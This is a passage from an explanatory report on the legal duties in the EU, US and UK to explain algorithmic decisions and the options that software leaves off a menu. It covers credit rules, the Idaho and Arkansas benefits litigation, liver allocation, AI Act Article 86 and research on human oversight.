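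The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data to reach its result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not use either to challenge the result. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation could be enough, telling her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result.

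For a loan that the risk filter removed, an adequate reply might tell the customer that the system estimated her risk of default at 9% against a limit of 8%, that her card balance was the main cause, and that the estimate would have been 7.5% if the balance had been €1,000 lower. A US notice would only have to name the card balance. Because the Court's test includes the word "actually", a lender that sent a plausible explanation that did not match its model would fail the test, however clearly it wrote.

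Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally denied access to information if disclosing it would endanger a business secret. The Court ruled out such a general exclusion. A firm that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interest against the person's and decides how much she may see. A person without technical training therefore doesn't have to argue about a document she has never seen.

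The process can still be slow, as CK's case shows, and the Court left the weighing to national authorities, who could reach different results for similar models. A firm would be safer preparing an explanation that gives the main factors and one or two counterfactuals without revealing the weights. It could then give the customer something useful while the authority considers the rest.

### Whether these rights reach a missing option

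The GDPR removes some of the obstacles that menus face in US law. The customer could ask a European lender about an automated decision even if she had taken out a loan, because the right to ask does not depend on a refusal letter. But the lender could reply that no decision significantly affected her, since three loans were available. That reply would plainly be wrong if the filter had removed every loan, but the lender would have a stronger case if it had removed one that was slightly cheaper. Neither ruling settles when removing options from a menu significantly affects a customer.

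Even a customer who won that point might not learn the profit figures. The Court's test concerns how a firm used her personal data, and both the default estimate and her predicted chance of accepting each loan come from that data. The lender's $300 profit on loan D is largely a fact about its own business, and the limit of three loans applied to everyone. A lender could explain both predictions faithfully and argue that it need not explain the profit or the limit, even though these kept D off the screen.

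The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, adopted in 2023, adds more specific duties from November 20, 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages, and each member state applies it through its own law. If a lender assesses creditworthiness partly by automated processing, the consumer can ask for a person to intervene. She can then give her own view, request a review, and get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and how it affected the decision. A lender that rejects an applicant must tell her without delay and disclose any automated processing it used.

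The right to an explanation applies even when a decision isn't fully automated, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee confirm each result. It also applies when the lender doesn't reject the applicant. But the right concerns the assessment of creditworthiness, which corresponds to the risk filter that Loan D passed, not to the ranking.

Some of the directive's other provisions apply more directly to the menu of options. A lender that uses automated processing of personal data to personalise an offer must tell the customer, which at least warns her that other people may see different offers. But this notice doesn't have to include the options that the lender left out or how it ranked them. The lender also can't use pre-ticked boxes to infer that she agreed to a loan or an extra service. The EU AI Act separately creates a right to an explanation for certain high-risk systems.

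### What banks must be able to tell supervisors

A bank may also have to explain a model to its supervisors, who can examine it in more detail than a customer can. The main US guidance on managing the risks of models was SR 11-7, issued in 2011. On April 17, 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

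Under the good practice described in SR 26-2, a bank should document its main assumptions, test whether a model performs as intended, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep an inventory of its models. People with enough expertise, independence and influence to change the model should challenge it. If a vendor won't disclose its code, the bank should still try to understand the model's design, development data and performance.

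The guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies promise not to issue supervisory criticism merely because a bank departs from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, warns bankers not to relax too much. It notes that the Government Accountability Office had found that the old guidance was legally a rule despite its label, and predicts that examiners will keep asking how banks test their AI systems.

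The guidance's definition of a model leaves out some of the steps that produce a menu. It covers complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates, but not simple arithmetic or fixed rules that don't use such theories. At the invented lender, models would estimate default risk and acceptance. But multiplying acceptance by profit is simple arithmetic, and showing three loans is a fixed rule, so a bank could follow the guidance carefully and never review the steps that excluded loan D. The agencies also define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and their examples are mainly losses, reporting errors and bad decisions at the bank. A ranking that reliably earns the bank more money from its customers might therefore look like a success. A bank can still include the whole funnel in its inventory, and it would be sensible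 to do so.

SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI, including the language models that write options, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave each bank to choose suitable controls. If a bank's chatbot writes borrowing options for a customer, SR 26-2 does not set out a method for checking them. Regulation B still applies if the chatbot declines an application.

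The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that a request for information on banks' use of AI would come "in the near future". It is unclear whether the request has been issued. It would only collect comments, so it would not create any duties. The bulletin also cancelled the office's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

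### Colorado's law and the court order

Colorado has gone further than the federal government, at least on paper. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI law with Senate Bill 26-189, which covers automated technology that materially influences consequential decisions. According to the National Law Review, the state's Department of Law adopted rules under the new law on November 19. The rules extend to loan servicing and debt collection, so they can cover repayment plans that software proposes to someone who has fallen behind on payments.

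A company must tell consumers that it uses such technology, and give further information within 30 days of an adverse decision. A lender can use its federal adverse action notice to give this information if the notice also meets the state's requirements. The consumer can ask to see and correct the personal data behind the decision, and can request a meaningful review by a person where that is commercially reasonable. A company that refuses the review because of cost or difficulty must support its refusal with specific evidence.

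The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but a federal court has temporarily restricted enforcement while it hears a challenge. Colorado lenders should probably prepare to comply anyway, because the order could end at short notice and most of the work, such as recording which data the system used, would also help them write federal notices.

The law covers technology that influences a decision, so a company isn't exempt just because an employee made the final choice. But the law requires the detailed disclosure only after an adverse outcome. A borrower in arrears may not appear to have had an adverse outcome if they accept one of three repayment plans without knowing that the software rejected a cheaper fourth.

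### Duties that apply to the menu itself

Advice rules narrow the gap because they apply to what a firm recommends, not only to what it refuses. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, a lender that gives advice must consider a sufficiently large number of the loans in its range, recommend suitable ones and act in the consumer's best interests. A plain price list is not advice, but a screen that uses a customer's details to pick three loans and labels them "best matches" looks much more like it, although a lender would probably dispute this.

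A suitability test does not show that a customer was offered the best option. All three loans on the customer's screen could have been suitable, meaning she could afford them and they met her needs, and D could still have been better. EU rules on investment advice come closer to requiring a comparison, since a firm must assess whether an equivalent product could meet the client's needs, taking cost and complexity into account. US brokers who recommend investments to ordinary customers must also consider reasonably available alternatives. US law has no general duty of this kind for ordinary consumer loans, and the mortgage safe harbour covers only some home loans.

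The United Kingdom's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, applies even where a firm gives no advice. Firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, avoid causing them foreseeable harm, check that prices represent fair value and monitor the results. If a lender could see from its own data that many customers paid more because its ranking hid a cheaper loan, it would find the ranking hard to defend to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The duty does less for the individual customer, who can complain to an ombudsman but can't sue for a breach. The lender has to justify its menu mainly to the FCA.

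In the United States, the nearest equivalent for comparison sites was Circular 2024-01, in which the CFPB warned that a site could break the law against abusive practices if it steered people to products because they paid the site more. The bureau withdrew this circular in May 2025, together with the two on adverse action notices. The statute still bans abusive practices, including taking unreasonable advantage of a consumer who reasonably relies on a firm to act in her interests. To use this ban against the loan site that ranked by commission, an enforcer would need to show that borrowers reasonably relied on the site in this way, and a heading such as "best for you" would help to prove that they did.

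Firms must also avoid misleading people about a menu, whether or not they have to give reasons for it. Credit Karma had to pay over its use of the label "pre-approved", and Schwab over its explanation of how it had set the amount of cash in its portfolios. These cases give firms a reason to describe menus accurately, but firms can also reduce their risk by saying less about them.

One UK rule would have fitted loan D almost exactly. In 2020 the FCA began requiring mortgage advisers to explain their recommendation when they recommend a mortgage that is not the cheapest suitable one. The rule requires this contrastive explanation even when the customer gets her loan. If it had covered the branch loan, the adviser could not have complied, because his screen did not show loan D. For him to comply, the lender would have had to add the cheapest suitable loan to his screen.

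## Giving reasons for options in public decisions

The law often requires public bodies to explain decisions that a private firm could leave unexplained, because people usually cannot go elsewhere. A borrower who dislikes the three loans a bank offers can try another bank, but a taxpayer cannot choose a different tax authority, and someone who relies on a state programme for help with washing and eating usually has no alternative.

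Courts also need the explanation, because a judge reviewing an official decision normally asks whether the official had the legal power, considered the relevant facts and reasoned sensibly, rather than what she would have chosen herself. She can't tell without knowing the reasons. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that judges must assess an agency's decision on the grounds the agency relied on at the time, so its lawyers cannot defend the decision later with a better argument. This rule comes close to requiring a faithful explanation. If an agency asked a language model afterwards why it had proposed an option, the answer would be the kind of reason that *Chenery* excludes.

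A person affected by a decision also needs reasons to be able to object to it. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York had to give welfare recipients notice and a hearing before it stopped their payments. A recipient who doesn't know why her payments are about to stop can't show that the city has confused her with someone else.

English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, although judges often find one where fairness requires it. In *Doody* (1993), for example, the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to tell life prisoners why he had set the minimum time they would serve.

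### Courts that asked about a missing option

Public law sometimes requires a government agency to explain why it left out an option. In 1981 the US road safety agency scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It reasoned that carmakers would mostly fit belts that drivers could detach, so the rule would save few lives. In *State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held that the agency had acted unlawfully, partly because it had never explained why it didn't require airbags instead.

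The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Moseley* (2014). The London borough of Haringey had lost some of its funding for council tax relief, and it consulted residents on a plan to pass the cut on to people who claimed the relief. The council didn't mention that it could instead raise council tax, cut services or use its reserves. The court held that residents needed to know about the realistic alternatives and why the council had rejected them.

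Neither ruling requires a public body to discuss every possible alternative. Both concern general policies, but most people encounter an algorithmic menu as an offer made to them individually. Three cases involving individual offers show how much public bodies could explain when people asked.

### Idaho's care budgets

In Idaho, Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for services that help adults with developmental disabilities live outside institutions. Each participant gets a yearly budget and a plan of services that must fit within it, so the budget rules out every more expensive plan. According to *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, a state contractor's assessors interviewed each participant and a guardian or relative, and software called the budget tool turned their answers into a dollar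 figure.

In July 2011 the state changed the tool's weights, variables and constant, and many budgets fell. Courthouse News reports a fall from $54,965 to $24,476, about 55%. The state's notices gave only the new amount, according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage (2015). Participants sued in 2012, complaining that the Department of Health and Welfare was keeping its formula secret.

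The department asked the federal district court to approve its proposed notice. Judge Lynn Winmill refused because the notice offered "nothing more than the general explanation that several factors may have affected" the budget. He wanted to know which combination of factors had affected each person's budget. According to ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*, this was the third time in just over two years that a federal court had rejected the department's explanations.

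The department appealed, arguing that calculating a lower budget did not trigger the right to a hearing or deprive anyone of property (Willamette Law Online, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, 2015). On that view, the department had made no decision that it needed to explain. The lender that never showed its customer loan D could offer a similar defence. The federal appeals court disagreed in 2015. It upheld Winmill's rejection of the notice and kept the ban on budget cuts in place until a court approved a proper notice (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2019).

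A formula with weights and a constant makes the explanation Winmill wanted fairly easy to produce. In this invented example, the budget is a constant plus a sum for each point of need:

| | Before | After | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $9,000 | $6,000 | −$3,000 |
| Dollars per point of need | $600 | $450 | −$9,000 |
| Points of need | 60 | 62 | +$900 |
| Budget | $45,000 | $33,900 | −$11,100 |

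(As with loan A's score, the exact split between the second and third rows depends on which change comes first.)

This participant needs slightly more help than before, and her budget fell only because the state changed the formula. If she persuaded a hearing officer that the assessor had missed 4 points of need, she would recover just $1,800. A list of "factors" would encourage her to argue about her own condition, but she would do better to ask why the state now pays $450 a point.

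When experts for the participants examined that question, they found serious problems. Richard Eppink, the ACLU lawyer who represented the participants, said in a 2017 interview that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its historical records before building the formula because they contained errors or made no sense. He also said that the state's own tests had shown unexplained differences between regions. In 2016 Winmill ruled that the department "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", as quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. An accurate notice would have made the formula easier to challenge, but the formula would still have been unsound.

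The parties settled that year. Idaho agreed to develop a new system, and National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* adds that participants could copy their assessment records, including the book in which the assessor had marked the scores. Ten years after the settlement, the case still offers little support for litigation as a way to repair a menu. ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that the state has yet to introduce a fair replacement, and that in 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside official who helps carry out its orders, to speed up the work.

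Idaho also considered another assessment tool, whose publisher did not allow Medicaid recipients to read the manual. The state asked the court to let it enforce that policy. Magistrate Judge Candy Dale refused. According to the ACLU of Idaho, she wrote that keeping the manual from people throughout the process, including their appeals, "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process". Idaho would have to persuade the publisher to release the manual or choose a different tool.

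### Arkansas's home-care hours

Arkansas pays aides to help elderly and disabled people at home with tasks such as bathing and dressing. Until 2016, nurses assessed each person and used their judgement to decide how many hours of help to award each week. The state then adopted an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their diagnoses and answers to questions, and each group received a set number of hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide for people in the programme, lists some of the relevant facts, including pressure sores, tube feeding, weight loss and how much help someone needs to turn over in bed.

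Older participants could previously get up to about 48 hours a week and younger disabled people up to 56. Under the new system, most were limited to fewer than 40, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. The system reduced hours for 47% of participants, including Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, bedridden and had advanced dementia. Her hours fell from 46 to 35.

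Jacobs sued in federal court. After a three-day trial, the judge ordered the Department of Human Services to restore her hours until it explained in writing the specific reasons for the change, as Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) describes. A nurse could not have met this order by reporting every answer she entered, because she did not control the group boundaries or the hours for each group.

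The plaintiffs in a separate state lawsuit alleged that the algorithm had cut their hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). The litigation exposed errors as well as contestable choices. The Verge reported in 2018 that a software vendor had mistakenly installed a version that ignored problems related to diabetes. The system also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people, mostly by lowering their hours. In another case, an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems. Finding these errors required tracing which version ran and what answers were entered, because none of them would have been visible in the algorithm's published design.

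In May 2018 state judge Wendell Griffen ruled against the department on different grounds, finding that it had not properly told the public about the new method before adopting it. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, he found that the public notice did not describe the specific nature and significance of the change, and the department was appealing. Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm until it adopted the rule correctly. A bank that starts ranking loans by profit has no similar duty to announce the change and invite objections.

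This protection can be limited, because a court that faults how an agency adopted a menu may leave the menu unchanged. The department soon adopted an emergency rule that let it keep using the formula. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state's supreme court overturned that finding by five votes to two, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette.

The state also could not simply return to the old system. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* quotes a federal Medicaid official who said that nurses could not use their discretion to allocate hours. With discretion, two nurses may give different hours to people with the same needs. The algorithm gave the same hours for the same answers, but that consistency is little help to people with cerebral palsy if the algorithm makes the same mistake for all of them.

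At the start of 2019, Arkansas replaced the groups with a method that allots time to individual tasks. This gives people something more specific to dispute, such as whether an aide can bathe them in 15 minutes. Disputes continued, and in 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000 to settle another lawsuit over lost services. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023), the department also promised changes to prevent improper cuts in the programme, which by then served about 11,000 people.

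### Who gets a donated liver in the UK

The UK's scheme for donated livers is much better documented, but its rules are still hard to defend to everyone they affect. When a donor dies after a brain injury, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for adults across the country who are waiting for a liver. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* reports that the score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the offer, which doctors and the patient can accept or decline. Other patients get a choice only if the offer moves down the list to them.

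Before 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose a patient mainly by need. A patient could ask her own doctors why they had picked someone else. Doctors at the local centre still choose the patient when the donor's heart stopped before donation, as happens in about half of donations, so the country uses both systems.

According to the British Liver Trust, the NHS considered three goals for the scheme. It could give livers to the sickest patients, to those who would live longest after a transplant, or to those who would gain the most from having one. It chose the third. The score compares a patient's predicted survival over five years with and without the transplant.

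The five-year limit has a large effect on younger patients. Suppose that two patients' survival were known exactly:

| | Patient aged 30 | Patient aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 3 years | 1 year |
| Survival with a transplant | 40 years | 12 years |
| Gain over a lifetime | 37 years | 11 years |
| Gain within five years | 2 years | 4 years |

The older patient ranks first on the five-year measure, and the younger one ranks first on the lifetime measure. The ranking depends on how many future years the score covers, so it can favor older patients even if no one entered a preference for them. Similarly, the racial gap in US tax audits resulted largely from which errors the tax authority chose to look for.

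One reason to look only five years ahead is that predictions become less reliable over longer periods. Another is that the 62-year-old in the example will die two years sooner without a liver. According to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias*, younger patients already waited longer before 2018, but the gap continued to widen. After the scheme began, livers shifted from younger to older patients, death rates on the waiting list became more equal across ages, and fewer people died in the short term. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the list fell in the first two years without worse survival after transplants. A longer wait is therefore evidence of a disadvantage, but it doesn't by itself show that the old system was fairer.

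When patients and charities asked for an explanation, NHS Blood and Transplant could describe the goal, the inputs and the calculation. It could not tell a patient when she would be offered an organ, because her score changes with each donor and her rank depends on who else is waiting. A useful answer would include how often she had been near the top, which facts had kept her below the patients who got offers, and whether she or her doctors could do anything to change that, though for a 30-year-old there may be nothing they could do.

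Changing the estimates behind the score also changes which patients rank first. NHS Blood and Transplant updated these estimates in October 2022. In an earlier simulation with revised estimates, patients with liver cancer ranked first more often than they had in practice, which NHS Blood and Transplant described as more equitable access for them. The simulation used the same patients with the same illnesses, so any explanation of a rank needs to identify the version of the score.

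A review of the whole scheme has since recommended changes. PSC Support's *NLOS* endorsed the recommendations that would help people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease. These patients wait longer for a transplant, and the charity argues that the score does not reflect their burden. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* reported that the review had finished and that the work was moving to implementation. Patients still depend on the current score until the new rules take effect.

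### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Idaho and Arkansas had to explain themselves because people sued under general principles of fairness. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a more specific right. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask for an explanation if:

- an organisation made a decision about her based on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the act
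- the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way
- she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

The organisation that used the system must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The agency or bank has this duty even if a vendor built the model, so it needs to obtain enough information from the vendor to give these explanations.

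Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including healthcare. It also covers certain systems in education, employment, policing, migration and the courts, as well as credit scoring, except for systems that detect fraud. Article 86 excludes one item on the list, safety systems for critical infrastructure such as the electricity supply.

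The right in Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it. Data-protection rulings on credit scores already entitle people to an explanation of some automated decisions, so Article 86 should matter most when an official or loan officer made the final choice after seeing the system's output, as happens with many menus. But an organisation could still explain the main elements of its decision without listing the options the system had removed.

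The article might not cover a menu for two reasons. First, the act does not treat software as AI if it only follows rules that people wrote, which might exclude something like Arkansas's groups. Second, a provider can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. That argument fails if the system profiles people, and a system that uses personal data to predict a claimant's needs or a borrower's risk generally does.

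### When Article 86 applies

The original act set 2 August 2026 as its general starting date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July 2026 and postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main duties for high-risk systems. For the high-risk systems in Annex III, these duties now start on 2 December 2027. The amendment did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. Going by the text, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026, the date the Austrian Social Ministry (2025) gave in a consumer guide before the change.

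An organisation that received a request today could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet, because the postponed sections include Article 6, the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. But anyone can already check whether Annex III lists the system. The organisation could also point to lawmakers' reasons for the delay, which were that technical standards and national authorities were late. An agency needs neither to tell someone how it reached a decision about them.

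The other objection, based on Article 111(2), seems stronger. If a high-risk system was already on the market or in use before the Chapter III date, the act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, this would let an agency that bought a benefits system in 2025 refuse an Article 86 request for years. The amendment's recitals discuss this grace period mainly in connection with providers' duties, which suggests a narrower purpose, but the article itself refers to the whole regulation.

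The right has formally taken effect, but whether people can use it in practice before December 2027 is uncertain, and a court may have to decide. An agency would be unwise to wait for the answer, because national law and the EU's data-protection rules may already require reasons, and someone who asks in 2027 about a decision from 2026 will need records that the agency kept at the time.

### What public registers and impact assessments disclose

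A right to an explanation is useful only to people who know that software affected them. Public registers are supposed to let them find out. The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form on which a public body describes a tool, and the government publishes the completed forms. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an impact assessment before using a system to make or support administrative decisions about people.

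| | UK record | Canadian assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Describe a tool to the public | Rate a system's risk and set safeguards |
| Contents | Purpose, owner, place in the decision, data, technical design, risks | Answers about the decision, the people affected, the data and the planned safeguards |
| Result | A published page | A published impact level from I to IV |
| Reasons for the individual | Not part of the standard | The directive requires a meaningful explanation of how and why the department decided |

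At Canadian levels I and II, a system can decide without direct human involvement, while at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. Departments answer the questions about their own systems, though, and can lower a system's level by reporting strong safeguards. For example, a system that scores 55% of the maximum risk is at level III, which starts just above 50%. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for safeguards, the method takes 15% off the risk score, which brings it to about 47% and level II. The department may then remove the person from the decision.

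Neither document is designed to list the options that a system removes. A UK record might accurately describe a tool as one that "recommends next steps to caseworkers" but omit that it never recommends a particular step the law allows. Adding three questions would help: which options the tool can produce, which legally permitted options it cannot produce, and who set the limit on how many it shows.

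Coverage has also been poor. The UK government made the standard mandatory for central departments in February 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records as of January 2025. The number has risen since, but the completion rate is unknown because there is no full list of the tools that should have records. Departments can also withhold details for reasons such as national security.

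Canada exempted systems that departments had developed or bought before April 2020 from assessment, and has published only a few dozen assessments. In November 2025 the government launched a register of more than 400 AI systems. Many of these, such as translation tools, make no decisions about people and so don't need an assessment, but an outsider often can't tell which systems needed one and didn't get it. Publishing a one-line reason for each exemption would let outsiders check.

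Software may therefore have shaped a person's options even if she finds nothing in a register. The registers are more useful to journalists, lawyers and auditors, who can find a tool's name and owner in a record and then ask for the details it leaves out.

### Options put to ministers

A minister's choice among policies may affect millions of people, but none of them receives a notice explaining the options. Someone can sometimes challenge the policy in court, as in *State Farm*, but many budget and economic decisions never reach a court. For those decisions, accountability depends on the written advice and on whether a legislature can see it.

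Britain already has some of the necessary procedures. Under the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising policies, officials start with a long list of options and narrow it to a short list that includes carrying on as before. This process is similar to the lender's, and officials are expected to explain how they narrowed the list. If a minister insists on spending that the department's most senior official considers poor value, that official asks for a written direction, which the government normally publishes.

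Parliament often can't see the rest. Freedom of information law lets departments withhold material about the making of policy if the public interest favours secrecy. Civil servants who appear before committees speak for their ministers and do not normally disclose the advice they gave. A sound argument for this secrecy is that officials who expect their advice to be published soon may stop writing down awkward options, which would make the record less honest.

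A committee can examine a menu without reading every frank sentence about it. Suppose that a health minister receives three options for shortening hospital waiting lists. A language model proposed 18, and officials who manage bookings added two more. The record might show:

| Step | Options removed | Options left | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined list | | 20 | |
| Outside the department's legal powers | 6 | 14 | Department lawyers |
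| Over the spending limit | 7 | 7 | Finance team |
| Unlikely to work within a year | 3 | 4 | Policy team |
| Opposed by surgeons | 1 | 3 | Minister's private office |

The last row is the most useful to a legislator. It describes an option that was lawful, affordable and quick, which somebody removed because surgeons would object. That may have been a sensible political judgement, but the minister should have made it, and she may never have known the option existed.

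For a record of this kind to support scrutiny, it would need to contain:

- the question that officials or the minister asked, including any limit on cost, time or number of options
- every option considered, where it came from, and the prompt and model version if software wrote it
- each option removed, with the reason and the name of a person who accepted that reason
- the criterion used to rank the rest, and how the order changes under at least one other reasonable criterion
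- the main assumptions behind each forecast, and any specialist's disagreement
- the exact paper the minister saw, with its order and labels, and any further options she asked for
- what she chose and her own reason for choosing it.

An official's reason for an option should make sense without relying on the software's ranking. If her only reason is that the model ranked the option first, she should say so in the record, because legislators may want to attach conditions or an early review date to a policy that nobody can justify in advance.

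The prime minister in Harari's scene would have an almost empty record, but before she decided, her officials could write down what would happen if she did nothing, add at least one option of their own to the software's, and note which of the software's claims they had been able to check. This would take hours rather than weeks, and it would let parliament see later how much she knew.

Delaying publication can protect candour. Officials could complete the record before the minister decides, so that nobody can revise it afterwards, and deposit it with the national audit office. A committee could read it in private soon after the decision, and the government could publish the list of options and the reasons for removing any of them once the policy is in force. Market-sensitive or secret material might need a longer delay. The government should set the publication date in advance, because if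 it could choose the date later, it would have an obvious reason to wait whenever a removed option turned out to have been the best one.

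## Making the human choice a real check

The Home Office answered criticism of its caseworker tool by saying that a person reviews every recommendation. Lavingia said that no VA contract ended without human review. Both relied on the claim that a menu is safe because a person makes the final choice. That is true only if the person notices when a menu is bad and can do something about it. An adviser looking at loans A, B and C may spot a wrong price, but he can't tell from his screen that loan D exists.

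### Information the system lacks

The best argument for a human check is that people often have information the system lacks. A customer may tell the adviser that she expects to move abroad next year, which the application form has no box for. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied credit lending, found human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases.

Some of the strongest evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scored the risk of each call from 1 to 20. A worker then decided whether to send an investigator. If the model gave a score of 18 or more for the risk that a child would be removed from home, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker who disagreed needed a supervisor's approval.

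Some of the tool's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it displayed the wrong score for some calls. The county disclosed the fault, so *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) could compare the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Its data covered 11,802 cases from before and after the launch.

The workers did use the tool. After the launch, they investigated 71% of the cases that met the model's threshold for a mandatory investigation, up from 58% before. But they investigated only 66% of the cases labeled mandatory, and 57% of those labeled by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that were underrated and about 30% of the others. The results of the visits suggest they were right, because social workers opened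 a case for more than half of the underrated families they visited, compared with 15% of the others.

The 57% is not an error rate, because some of those families may have needed a visit anyway. De-Arteaga and her co-authors could not run a controlled experiment, and many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. Below the highest scores, workers also showed little sign of noticing when a score was too high.

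De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well because they still heard the call, could open the original records, had time to read them, and had learned the job before the tool arrived. The branch adviser hears the customer too, but if he can't open the full product list, he has no independent way to learn about loan D. The hotline workers also never faced a missing option, because they could always choose whether to investigate.

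### Green's objection

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None requires an agency to test whether people can oversee a system before the agency adopts it.

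Ben Green argues that staff usually can't catch an algorithm's mistakes. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to find the algorithm's errors, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges do depart from risk scores, but often to detain people whom the tool recommended releasing, and some studies found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.

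Second, Green argues that a rule requiring oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so a score that isn't allowed to change any is useless. Oversight rules also tend to shift the blame onto the official who made the final choice.

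Checking menus for errors isn't enough, even if reviewers catch every one. Suppose a loan site ranks loans by commission and hires someone to check that each menu follows the ranking. She could do this perfectly and still approve a menu that hides the cheapest loan, because hiding it is consistent with the site's formula. Her approval would then make the formula harder to criticise.

Green proposes that an agency publish its case for using an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned human check works, and then get approval from the public or an elected body. He knew of the Allegheny study and treated it as an exception, but it shows that his first point doesn't always hold. Whether a check works seems to depend on what the reviewer can find out without the system, and reviewers can usually find out very little about options the system left out.

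### What hundreds of experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. The same researchers later built an automated system that repeats this analysis for generative AI, and *AutoAnalysis* (2026) reports its results from 420 papers.

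Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations.

| People and AI together, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, +0.53 means that the average person with AI help does better than about 70% of people without it. So the software usually helps the people who use it. But when the AI alone did better, adding a person made the result worse on average.

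In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (−0.54). One experiment found both results using the same design for different tasks. In sorting photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the software.

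This is a problem for anyone who relies on a human check, because organisations have the most reason to install a system where it outperforms their staff. Combinations of people and systems also did worse than the better of the two alone when people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27), as they do with a menu.

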